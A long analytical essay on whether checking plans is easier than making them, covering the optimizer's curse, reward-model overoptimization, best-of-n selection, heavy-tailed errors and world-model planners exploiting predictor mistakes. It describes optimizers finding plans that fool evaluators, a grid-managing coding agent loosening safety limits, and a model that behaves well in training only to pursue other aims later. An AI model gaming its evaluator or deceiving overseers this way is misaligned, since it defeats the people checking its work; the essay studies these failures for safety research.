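Critics of Wentworth's essay replied that his examples show that checking is hard, but not that it is as hard as making things. For example, it is easier to sit in a chair and find out whether it is comfortable than to build one. Wentworth accepts that some properties of almost anything are easy to check, but thinks these rarely include everything the buyer cares about. He argues that delegating to AI would be unsafe if even one property necessary for survival were hard to verify.

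Checking a real plan also requires predictions, which can be wrong. The STRIPS verifier was given a model that was assumed to be correct, but the diamond company's mine looked good because the predictor was wrong about the ore. Adding up the predicted carats more carefully would not have revealed the mistake. One commenter on Wentworth's essay lists zeppelins, supersonic transport and pigeon-guided bombs as ideas that looked good until people had put huge effort into developing them.

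Wei, too, accepts that some tasks are harder to check than to do. In *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese summary of his essay, NOTA6 (2026) mentions that checking every fact in an article can take longer than writing it, and that a scientific hypothesis is easy to propose but may take years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. Competition mathematics is hard to mark until somebody supplies an answer key, and code is hard to check until somebody writes thorough tests.

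Wei's "verifier's law" is that AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easier to check. According to *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, a second-hand summary of one of his talks, ease of checking depends on whether there is an objective truth, how fast the check is, whether it can run on many answers at once, how noisy it is, and whether it gives graded scores rather than only pass or fail. These conditions explain why training works well on such tasks, but they don't guarantee that the check stays accurate once a system has trained against it, because a score can match quality closely on ordinary answers and still be badly wrong about a few unusual ones.

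### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

A verifier's *average-case* accuracy is the share of plans from a particular source that it judges correctly. Its *worst-case* accuracy is how well it does on the plan it handles worst, so it is low if the verifier misjudges even one plan. The STRIPS check has perfect worst-case accuracy. For most other verifiers, researchers can measure only average-case accuracy.

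High average accuracy can be misleading even when nobody is trying to fool the verifier. Suppose a verifier approves every good plan and wrongly approves one bad plan in a thousand. If half of the proposer's plans are good, 99.9% of the plans it approves will be good. If only one plan in a million is good, it will approve about a thousand bad plans for every good one. Small error rates therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, where good plans are rare and generate-and-test is most tempting.

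Changing the proposer can have an even larger effect. Let ε be the chance that a plan from the original proposer is bad but passes the check. If a new proposer is at most r times as likely as the original to produce each such plan, its chance of producing one is at most rε. For instance, ranking four of the original proposer's plans and submitting the top one keeps r at four or less. But a proposer that has found one bad plan that passes can submit it every time. Every plan the verifier approves would then be bad, even though the verifier's accuracy on the original proposer's plans had not changed.

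Much of the discussion under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* is about which kind of accuracy matters. One commenter said that people find it easier to review a paper than to write one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Another replied that this is only true because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing one carried a death sentence. The first commenter answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

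The same commenter argued that checking software for security holes is hard because an attacker can hide a hole in one place while the defender has to look everywhere. But confirming a hole is usually easy once somebody points to it, so people could have AI systems look for holes and check only what they report. The commenter had looked at results from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly after someone explained them.

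A reported hole works like a certificate in NP because it proves that the code is unsafe. Safe code and safe plans have no matching certificate. One commenter pointed out that seeing a plan doesn't make it easy to verify that it contains no hidden message, even when it contains none. Another worried that people could fix every problem the AI reports and still never be able to trust it when it said that everything was fine. A planner that searches hard needs only one plan that fools its evaluator. AI reviewers could make such plans much rarer by reporting problems, but they couldn't show that none were left.

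### Turner's objection and Christiano's question

One proposed repair for the actor-and-grader design is to make both parts smarter while keeping the grader ahead. This seems feasible if evaluating plans is easier than generating them. Turner replies that evaluating isn't easier when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to defeat it. He suspects that even a human-level grader can't withstand a human-level actor whose only goal is a high rating. If the task is to make diamonds, for example, an honest plan for making them won't be the one that gets the highest rating. He sees no reason why the grader would hold up better as both got smarter.

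Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who favours using AI assistants to help people supervise other AI systems, doubts that the supervisor has to fall behind the planner. In a 2022 discussion, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture described a scenario in which the supervisor can judge plans only up to a day ahead. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and recommends a bad long-range plan, which the supervisor approves. Christiano asked how the planner had learned to plan a year ahead without acting on year-long plans, and why the supervisor couldn't learn in the same way.

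In Christiano's proposal, the planner and its supervisor share a network. One output chooses plans and learns from people's judgements of the consequences, while another answers questions about the plans and learns from people's judgements of its accuracy. Both see the same data, including the result if the planner consults a calculator. Alfour answered that a planner trained on increasingly complicated real tasks would learn new methods by interacting with the world, and that this kind of learning would be much harder to control. Christiano replied that this still didn't explain why the supervisor wouldn't also benefit from what the planner learned.

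I think this is the better side of that exchange, but it leaves Turner's objection standing.

A supervisor with all the planner's knowledge can still make mistakes, and the planner may have information about those mistakes. Christiano's work focuses on a related failure, in which the planner has implicit knowledge of a plan's consequences that the supervisor doesn't use when it answers.

Christiano and Turner also start from different planners. Christiano hopes that giving a low reward in training to any action the model knows people would dislike on reflection will produce a model that tries to do good things. Such a planner has no reason to look for its supervisor's weaknesses, so it may be enough for the evaluations to be accurate on average. Turner's actor already aims for a high rating, so its grader needs to hold up in the worst case. Christiano acknowledges that his approach can fail,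 either because the evaluations aren't good enough or because the model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other aims later.

### Measuring the gap in language models

Language models allow researchers to measure how much a fallible verifier loses. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had a model answer each question many times and tested different ways of picking one answer. *Pass@K* is the share of questions for which at least one of K answers is right, which is also the score that a perfect verifier would get. They define the generation-verification gap as

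gap = Pass@K − (share of questions for which the chosen answer is right).

A gap of zero means the verifier finds a right answer whenever there is one. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, using four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. They tested 33 verifiers, some of which were reward models (networks trained to score answers) and the rest language models prompted to act as judges. The table gives the average over all four sets and the results for GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

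| How the answer was chosen | Average | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 49.7% |
| Average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver (the researchers' method) | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% | 81.0% |

A perfect verifier would have raised the average by 23.5 percentage points over taking the first answer. The top-ranked reward model raised it by only 4.3 points and barely beat a majority vote without a verifier. On GPQA Diamond, choosing the best of 100 answers by the average score of ten reward models did slightly worse than taking the first answer. Having the model verify its own answers averaged about 68%, no better than taking the first answer.

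Weaver reduced the gap to 4.2 points by combining the same kinds of fallible verifiers more carefully. It turns their scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the least reliable verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how they agree with one another. It needs the right answers for only about 1% of the questions. The estimates assume that the verifiers err independently among right answers and among wrong ones. This is only partly true, and the researchers found that adding more verifiers helped less and less because they shared biases on hard questions.

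Checking also took a lot of computing. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that beating a majority vote with verifiers can take 10 to 128 times as much computing per question. They reduced this by training a small network to imitate Weaver's combined judgement, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. But training the small network first required judgements from a large group of compute-heavy verifiers.

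The size of the gap depends partly on the type of question. GPQA Diamond normally offers four options per question, so 100 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Some of the correct answers that a perfect verifier would pick may therefore be lucky guesses with bad reasoning behind them. The experiment also measures the verifiers' average-case accuracy, since Llama wasn't trained against them. A generator that had learned what they reward could cause them to make more mistakes.

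### Proofs with and without Lean

The same theorem can have a formal proof or an informal one. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. An informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose, needs an expert who can fill in the missing steps and notice a wrong one. *LLM verification* lists the soundness of a human-written proof among the things that take a lot of effort to check, and suggests asking a language model for a Lean proof that a machine can check.

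In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematics manuscripts, only some of which had Lean proofs. A computer can check the steps of those proofs without tiring or being swayed by a confident tone. Somebody has to read the other arguments, and a reader who finds no mistakes can't be sure there are none. Translating an argument into Lean would let a computer check it, but that takes work, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that Lean can't process every mathematical proof.

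OpenAI reported in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) concludes from this that expert review alone won't keep up as AI systems' arguments move further beyond what people can follow, so formal proofs become more important. Its author admits to not understanding the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics.

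Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, which may not be the theorem the mathematician intended. If the translation leaves out a condition, Lean can accept a proof of an easier theorem. Someone has to read the formal statement to check that it matches the intended one, though it is usually much shorter than the proof. Someone would also have to read the formal statement for the diamond company's plan, which would need to define "diamond" and "within budget" and cover every side effect the company wants to avoid.

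## What ranking does to the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose the diamond company's evaluator overrates some plans and underrates others, and its errors average zero. The score of a plan picked at random will be right on average, but the highest score will tend to be too high, because a plan is more likely to come first if the evaluator has overrated it.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this problem in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each option and rank the options by those estimates. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's simplest example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85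 on average.

The general proof is short. Let A be the plan that really is best and W the plan that wins. W scores at least as high as A, and its worth is no higher than A's, so

S(W) − V(W) ≥ S(A) − V(A).

The right-hand side is the error on A. It averages zero, because A is the best plan regardless of how the evaluator scores it. So the error on W averages at least zero, and more than zero if the errors ever cause a worse plan to win. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent of one another.

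The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart, because a plan that is far ahead of the others wins whatever the errors are. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 that replaced some faulty simulation results but kept this finding.

All this makes the winning score a poor forecast. It doesn't yet make the winning plan a poor choice.

### A million plans with ordinary errors

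Suppose the company's proposer draws plans independently, and their true yields follow a normal distribution with an average of 1,000 carats and a standard deviation of 100. The evaluator's errors are also normal, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100, and are independent of the yield. The scores then have a standard deviation of 100 × √2, or about 141 carats.

The highest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million averages 4.86. The best-scoring plan of five therefore scores about 164 carats above average, and the best of a million about 688.

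To find out how much of this is real, the company can use a formula that appears in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the average worth is μ and the errors X average zero, a plan with score s has an expected worth of

E[V | S = s] = μ + (s − μ) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Here the two variances are equal, so half of the excess score is real and half is error. The highest-scoring of five plans is worth 82 carats (0.82 standard deviations) more than an average plan and is overrated by the same amount. For the highest-scoring of a million plans, both figures are 344 carats (3.44 standard deviations).

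So the score becomes more misleading as the list gets longer, but the chosen plan keeps improving. This holds even for a much worse evaluator. If the errors had a standard deviation of 300 carats, the best plan of a million would be overrated by almost 1,400 carats, but it would still yield about 1,154, compared with 1,037 for the best of five.

### One fooling plan in a million

Now suppose that the same evaluator also mistakenly scores plans for imitation stones at 40,000 carats, although they yield no diamond. One proposal in a million is such a plan. It wins whenever it is on the list, and a longer list is more likely to contain one.

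| Plans ranked | Average yield without the fault | Chance of a fooling plan | Average yield with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,082 | 0.000005 | 1,082 |
| 100 | 1,177 | 0.0001 | 1,177 |
| 10,000 | 1,272 | 0.01 | 1,260 |
| 100,000 | 1,310 | 0.10 | 1,185 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,344 | 0.63 | 494 |

With the fault, the best list length is about 14,000 plans. Beyond that, the growing risk of imitations outweighs the benefit of extra choice, and a company that ranked a million plans would do worse than one that took the first plan it thought of.

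The two models lead to opposite advice because errors become rarer with size at different rates. With normal errors, the chance that error alone puts a plan 600 carats above average is about one in a billion, while the chance that a plan is 300 carats better than average and also overrated by 300 is about one in 550,000. Plans with very high scores therefore tend to be good as well as overrated. In the other model, the rare fault produces an error of 40,000 carats as easily as a small one, and no real diamond plan on a list of a million scores anywhere near 40,000.

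Someone who believes the first model will want the planner to consider as many plans as it can, while someone who believes the second will want it to stop well before the list is long enough to include a fault. Testing the evaluator on ordinary plans may not show which model is right. If the company checked 10,000 random plans by hand, it would have a 99% chance of finding no fault, and the evaluator would then appear to fit the first model.

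### Errors with heavy tails

An evaluator can be dangerous if its errors have a *heavy tail*, even if it has no single dramatic fault. A heavy tail means that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example, since a single day can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what heavy-tailed errors do to a planner that picks at random among all plans scoring above a threshold t. As the threshold rises,

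E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

The planner becomes extremely selective, and its choice is worth no more than an average plan. The theorem assumes that worth (V) and error (X) are independent, and that worth has a finite average. It also assumes that the error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail: for large x, the sum of two errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as one error is. Worth must also have a sufficiently lighter tail than error, so that t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, for some p greater than 1.

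For example, suppose that yields are normally distributed as before, but the chance of an error above x carats is (100/x)³ for x over 100. Then one plan in 8,000 is overrated by more than 2,000 carats. The chance that a plan's yield is really 2,000 carats above average, which is twenty standard deviations, is about one in 10^88. A plan that scores 2,000 carats above average therefore almost certainly does so because of error, and its score is very weak evidence of its yield.

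Kwa and colleagues also prove that raising the threshold increases expected worth without limit if worth has no upper limit, the error X is independent of worth, and the error's tail is light enough that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. The model with normal errors meets these conditions.

Independence matters a great deal here. Measure worth in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that the evaluator makes no errors on very good or very bad plans. On plans within one standard deviation of average, it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors have light tails and average zero at every level of worth. But a score of 10 requires either a plan that is really ten standard deviations above average, which practically never happens, or a middling plan with an error of about 9, which happens about once in 300,000 middling plans. Strong selection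 therefore picks middling plans. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, say the worth of the chosen plan tends to zero. It should tend to one, because plans at the top of the middling range need the smallest errors, but either way it stops improving.)

They then tested two reward models on thousands of sampled texts. In most tests the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because their largest sample had 30,000 texts and would probably contain no one-in-a-million faults. They also think that errors and worth are probably not independent in practice.

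### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence about a plan's worth. The planner starts with a *prior*, its beliefs about such plans before it sees any scores, and uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the score. When yields and errors are normally distributed, this gives the formula for E[V | S = s] above. The planner moves the winning score of 1,688 halfway back towards the average of 1,000 and expects 1,344 carats, which is what the plan yields on average. Others had the same idea independently. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes an article its author co-wrote that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis and was published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

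This correction lowers the scores but leaves the ranking unchanged if the evaluator is equally reliable for every plan. If some scores are less reliable than others, the ranking can change. Suppose the mine scores 1,500 carats with a standard error of 300, because nobody knows much about the ore, while the gas chamber scores 1,300 with a standard error of 50. With the same prior as before, the planner keeps a tenth of the mine's excess over the prior mean and four fifths of the chamber's. The corrected scores are 1,050 for the mine and 1,240 for the chamber, which now ranks first.

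How well the correction handles the imitation stones depends on what the planner assumes about errors. If it assumes that every error comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, it will cut the score of 40,000 to 20,500, and the imitations will still win easily. If its prior allows for a one-in-a-million fault, it will treat the score as a sign of that fault, because real diamond plans never score anywhere near that high. It will then expect no diamonds from the plan and choose another.

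Turner objects that the correction depends on the prior and the error estimates being right. If they contain large flaws, a search over a very wide range of plans will probably find and magnify them. He doesn't think this matters much for short lists. If he were choosing between three research projects for next month and was grumpy when he considered the second, he might pass over the best one, but he wouldn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

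I think Turner is right that no correction makes an unlimited search safe, but a correction can make a limited search much safer. If the company's correction catches 99% of the plans that fool the evaluator, the remaining ones turn up once in a hundred million proposals. The company can then rank about a hundred times as many plans at the same risk, provided the proposer still draws them independently.

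### Best-of-n in theory and experiment

Language models made long lists convenient to study. In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes n answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model instead, which they called the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, used those to pick answers, and then scored the picks with the gold standard.

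To measure how hard a method selects, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers differ as a group from the answers the model would normally give. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for the square root of this number, they found that the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score rises until d = α/2β and then falls. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its prediction at n = 60,000, and it held. That is a smaller stretch than it sounds, since d grows only from 2.4 to 3.2. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler.

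Normally distributed, independent errors can't explain the decline, because the gold score would keep rising with them. Gao and colleagues think that strong selection picks answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and worth depend on each other, as in the middling plans example.

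*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the decline in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate evaluator. GPT-4 judged the models' answers, and its judgments followed the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning.

More recent theory explains why longer lists can hurt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare the answer that best-of-n picks with a target, such as the answers of a better model. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the answers the language model normally writes, and let C be a number that is low if the language model already writes answers like the target's fairly often. If rewards run from zero to one and n is large enough, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most about

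C × log(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²),

leaving out constants. The first term shrinks as n grows because a longer list is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because ranking n answers can make any particular answer up to n times as likely. The average squared error of the chosen answer can therefore be up to n times ε², and its average error up to the square root of that.

The best n is roughly (C × log(1/ε) / ε)^(2/3). If we ignore the logarithm, cutting the evaluator's errors to a tenth makes the best list less than five times as long. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss does grow as the second term does. They construct these cases by putting the reward model's errors on answers that the language model rarely writes. A list usually has to be long to include such answers, as with the imitation stones.

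Best-of-n selects harder whenever it draws more answers. The proposed alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits in advance how much more likely selection can make any answer, and extra draws only help it follow that limit more exactly. If the designer sets the limit well, the loss is guaranteed to be at most about √(C × ε²), and this guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. Setting the limit well depends on C and ε, which the designer may not know.

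### What the evaluator would need to know

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much good a reward model can do if it learned from M comparisons, each showing which of two answers someone preferred. In their model, the worth of the answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others, so even a perfect use of the data can't beat picking the best of those 2M. If all the compared answers are relevant to the question, the gain over an average answer is therefore at most

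σ × √(2 log(1 + 2M)).

A second limit, σ × √(2K), applies when the selection has a KL divergence of at most K. Selecting harder than about K = log M therefore brings little benefit and risks making things worse.

The first limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. It is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and about 5.2σ for 300,000. Doubling the limit requires raising M to roughly its fourth power. Aouad and colleagues tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, training much smaller reward models on its preferences, and using the smaller models to choose from up to 8,192 answers. With noiseless comparisons, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain they could reach. log M did nearly as well, and slightly better in some runs with noise, so the experiments show that the gain grows slowly but don't establish its exact formula.

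Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a similar model to argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect goal will usually cause a catastrophe. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. An incompetent agent would do little harm because it wouldn't get its changes accepted.

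By their main theorem, the agent's goal must contain at least D/a bits of information about the designer's wishes to avoid this. D measures how far the required performance is above what the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal, and a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, taken for the outcome where that chance is highest. Suppose outcomes have values up to 1, the designer requires 0.5, and pursuing an arbitrary goal would achieve 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the goal must contain at least 2.3 billion bits about what the designer wants, because describing one good outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it.

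The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A real evaluator is useful because it can generalize from plans it has seen to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that a group may be about as hard to reach as a single outcome. That seems doubtful for broad groups. An agent that can't produce one exact arrangement of diamonds in the vault may well be able to produce some arrangement, in which case a is close to one and the requirement is small.

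They also prove that limited optimization can help even when the goal contains very little information. If the starting options differ in value, then for any number of bits, however small, some imperfect goal with that much information lets a sufficiently restrained agent do better than an agent that knows nothing.

### Following the score uphill

The best-of-n results assume that the proposer draws its plans without using any scores. Many planners instead use the score of one plan to decide what to try next. If the evaluator is a neural network, the planner can also calculate its *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each part of the plan would change the score.

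Suppose a plan for the gas chamber has 1,000 switches. Each switch raises or lowers the real yield by one carat, and independently raises or lowers the evaluator's error by one carat. If the proposer sets the switches at random, yield and error each have a standard deviation of about 32 carats. Of a million such plans, the one with the highest score yields about 109 carats more than average and is overrated by the same amount.

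A planner that flips one switch at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score, does much better with only 1,000 checks. At about 500 switches, yield and error change in the same direction, and the planner sets all of these to "up". At the others the two effects cancel, so flipping them doesn't change the score. The planner gains about 500 carats of real diamond and overrates the plan by another 500. A random proposer would set all 500 of those switches to "up" about once in 10^150 draws. Picking from n candidates makes any outcome at most n times as likely, but that limit on ranking doesn't apply here because each check changes what the planner proposes next.

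In this example, using the evaluator to guide the search finds a better plan with a thousandth of the checks. But it also removes the protection that rarity gave against the imitation stones. If every small step from real diamonds towards imitations raises the score, the planner will arrive at imitations even if a random proposer would never have suggested them. If the fault is isolated, so that plans close to it score no better than others, the gradient doesn't help the planner find it, and rarity still protects the company.

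Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, in which each step slightly changes the model produced by the previous step. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model, as measured by KL divergence, before its answers improved or deteriorated by the same amount. At equal scores from the small reward model, the two methods' results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak on the gold standard. Reinforcement learning therefore did no more damage than best-of-n in that experiment. The researchers warned that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that were.

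Kwa and colleagues used gradients to search for texts that one of their reward models would overrate. After 1,000 rounds, the search had found a text that the language model Llama would write about once in 10^582 attempts, far too rarely for sampling to find it in practice. The reward model gave this text a score of only about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for Llama's ordinary answers, so the error was not enormous. Kwa and colleagues note that a stronger search might still find an enormous one.

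## Planners that search with a learned model or value function

Robots and game-playing programs are a good test of whether search finds an evaluator's mistakes. They search for a plan every time they act, and researchers can carry out the plan to see whether it works.

Suppose a robot has to push a block to a marked spot. Its predictor is a neural network that has learned from recordings what the camera will see after each action. To test a plan, the planner gives the network the current image and the first action. It feeds the predicted image back in with the second action, and so on to the end. In practice, the network works with a compressed list of numbers, z, instead of an image. If f is the network and a_t is the action at step t, each prediction is z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t), and the plan's cost is the squared distance between the last prediction and the goal:

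cost = ‖z_{H+1} − z_goal‖².

A lower cost is a better score. H, the number of actions in the plan, is the *horizon*.

The planner can search for a low-cost action sequence in several ways. The *cross-entropy method* draws, say, 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats. *Gradient-based planning* starts with one random sequence and repeatedly changes all its actions slightly in the direction that lowers the cost.

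Neither method checks its predictions against the real world during the search. If the network wrongly predicts that an odd combination of movements will slide the block through a wall, that combination scores well and the search treats it as a good plan.

### The fireballs that never came

Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration in *World Models* (2018). They used a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. Then they trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game.

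The controller reacts to each moment and doesn't compare plans while it plays. The search happened during training, when an evolutionary algorithm tried many controllers and favoured those that survived longest in the learned game.

In early runs, the algorithm found a controller whose movements sometimes kept the monsters from ever firing. If a fireball began to form, the player's movements made it disappear. This doesn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that such tricks were easier to find because the controller had access to the predictor's internal state, as if a player could see the game engine's memory.

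To counter this, they made the learned game more random. The predictor produces a range of possible next moments, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the game samples from that range. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested each one in the real game. The table gives the average scores.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
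|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the learned game and no better than random play in the real one. But at 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, no matter what the player did. A controller that stood still would have scored just as well, so the result at that temperature shows that the model predicted badly, not that the search exploited it. The disappearing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because making them disappear depended on particular movements.

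Randomness makes such a trick less reliable because the same movements no longer always produce the same result. It also made the learned game harder than the real one, which is why the controller trained at 1.15 did better in the real game. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the controller learned less.

### When a longer search loses a good plan

Newer world models predict far more accurately, but planners still find their errors. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied DINO-WM, a published world model that predicts images in compressed form. On a task of steering a ball through a maze, gradient-based planning steadily lowered the predicted distance to the goal but barely reduced the true distance. The cross-entropy method lowered both, with almost no gap between them.

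The cross-entropy method is not safe on every task, however. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran planners' current plans in a simulator after every round of search. They too found no problem with the cross-entropy method on the same maze task. But on a task called Wall, which requires moving through a door into another room, the method's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost fell throughout.

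The planner had therefore found working plans and replaced them with worse ones. It solved 122 Wall problems at some point in its 30 rounds, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

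They also compared the predicted and true costs of the plans under consideration. On Wall, 85% of the predicted cost difference between two plans was real after ten rounds, but only 44% was real after twenty. A likely reason is that the early rounds remove the plainly bad plans, and the remaining plans' scores differ mostly because of the predictor's errors. This is the selection effect from the previous section, but each round also moves the proposer towards the overrated plans.

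The researchers traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moved one. The network learned both rates and predicted that an action would move the agent half as far as it does. The failed plans exploited this error with actions that were too large. After the researchers retrained the network on corrected positions, the planner lost only 5% of the problems it had solved, and its success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

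None of the scores computed from the predictions reliably separated working plans from failed ones. The failed plans had low predicted costs and realistic predicted endings because the search had selected them for those qualities.

### Shorter horizons and disagreement penalties

Small prediction errors grow as a planner looks further ahead, since every prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose a predictor adds an error of one millimetre at each step, and each step also enlarges the existing error by a fifth. After H steps, the total error is

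(1.2^H − 1) / 0.2 millimetres,

which is about 7 millimetres after five steps and 47 centimetres after twenty-five. A shorter horizon keeps the planner in the range where its predictions are still good. It also leaves fewer possible plans, and so fewer chances to find a bad one that scores well.

Most robot planners combine a limited horizon with *replanning*. They carry out the first part of a plan, look at what happened, and plan again. In tests by Tian and colleagues, the cross-entropy method, stopped after ten rounds, solved 54% of the Wall problems with its first plan. A second plan raised that to 88%. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%.

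Replanning can't undo a first step that breaks something, and a planner with a short horizon misses later consequences. If the diamond company planned only one month ahead, it would never build a gas chamber that took six months to produce anything. It could also estimate how promising its position is at the end of each month, but that estimate is another evaluator with its own errors.

Another remedy is to train several predictors on the same data, each from a different random start, and lower a plan's score when they disagree:

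penalized score = average score − λ × spread of the scores,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The idea is that predictors tend to agree about familiar plans and differ about strange ones. Suppose four predictors give the gas chamber 1,900, 2,000, 2,000 and 2,100 carats, and give some odd plan 500, 1,000, 3,500 and 9,000. The odd plan wins on average score, by 3,500 to 2,000. If λ is 1 and the spread is the standard deviation, the penalty cuts the odd plan to about 130 carats and the gas chamber only to about 1,930.

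The penalty does not correct a mistake that all the predictors share. On Wall, a penalty based on five predictors raised success from 39% to 61%, while correcting the data gave 82%. If the predictors all learned from the same wrong positions, they would have shared much of the error.

Tian and colleagues got better results with a different penalty. They trained a small network to estimate the total movement between two successive states, and they lowered a plan's score when that estimate didn't match the plan's actions. This raised success on Wall to 76% and on the cube task from 64% to 79%, with at most 3.1% more planning time. The penalty did not help planners that rarely lost good plans, and their success sometimes fell, for instance from 100% to 92% on the maze task.

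Doubling the number of search rounds lowered the repaired planner's success on Wall from 76% to 65%. This is still far better than the 28% without the penalty, but the drop suggests that a long enough search can find plans that get past the penalty too. Doubling the rounds did no clear harm on the other two tasks tested.

### Training the predictor on its failures

If the planner keeps finding plans that the predictor gets wrong, an obvious response is to train the predictor on those plans. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with gradient-based planning. They ran the planner's plans in a simulator, added the recorded outcomes to the training data and trained the predictor further.

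They compared this with *adversarial training*, which needs no simulator and no plans. For each recorded step, they calculated which small change to the state and action would most increase the prediction error. They then trained the predictor on the changed state and action, keeping the true next state as the target.

The table gives the share of 50 problems solved, with replanning after every action.

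| Task | Gradient planning, original predictor | After training on its own plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Move a two-jointed arm | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Training on the planner's own plans helped on only one of three tasks. Adversarial training helped on all four, and gradient-based planning then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in about a tenth of the time. (With 50 problems per task, differences of a few points could be chance.)

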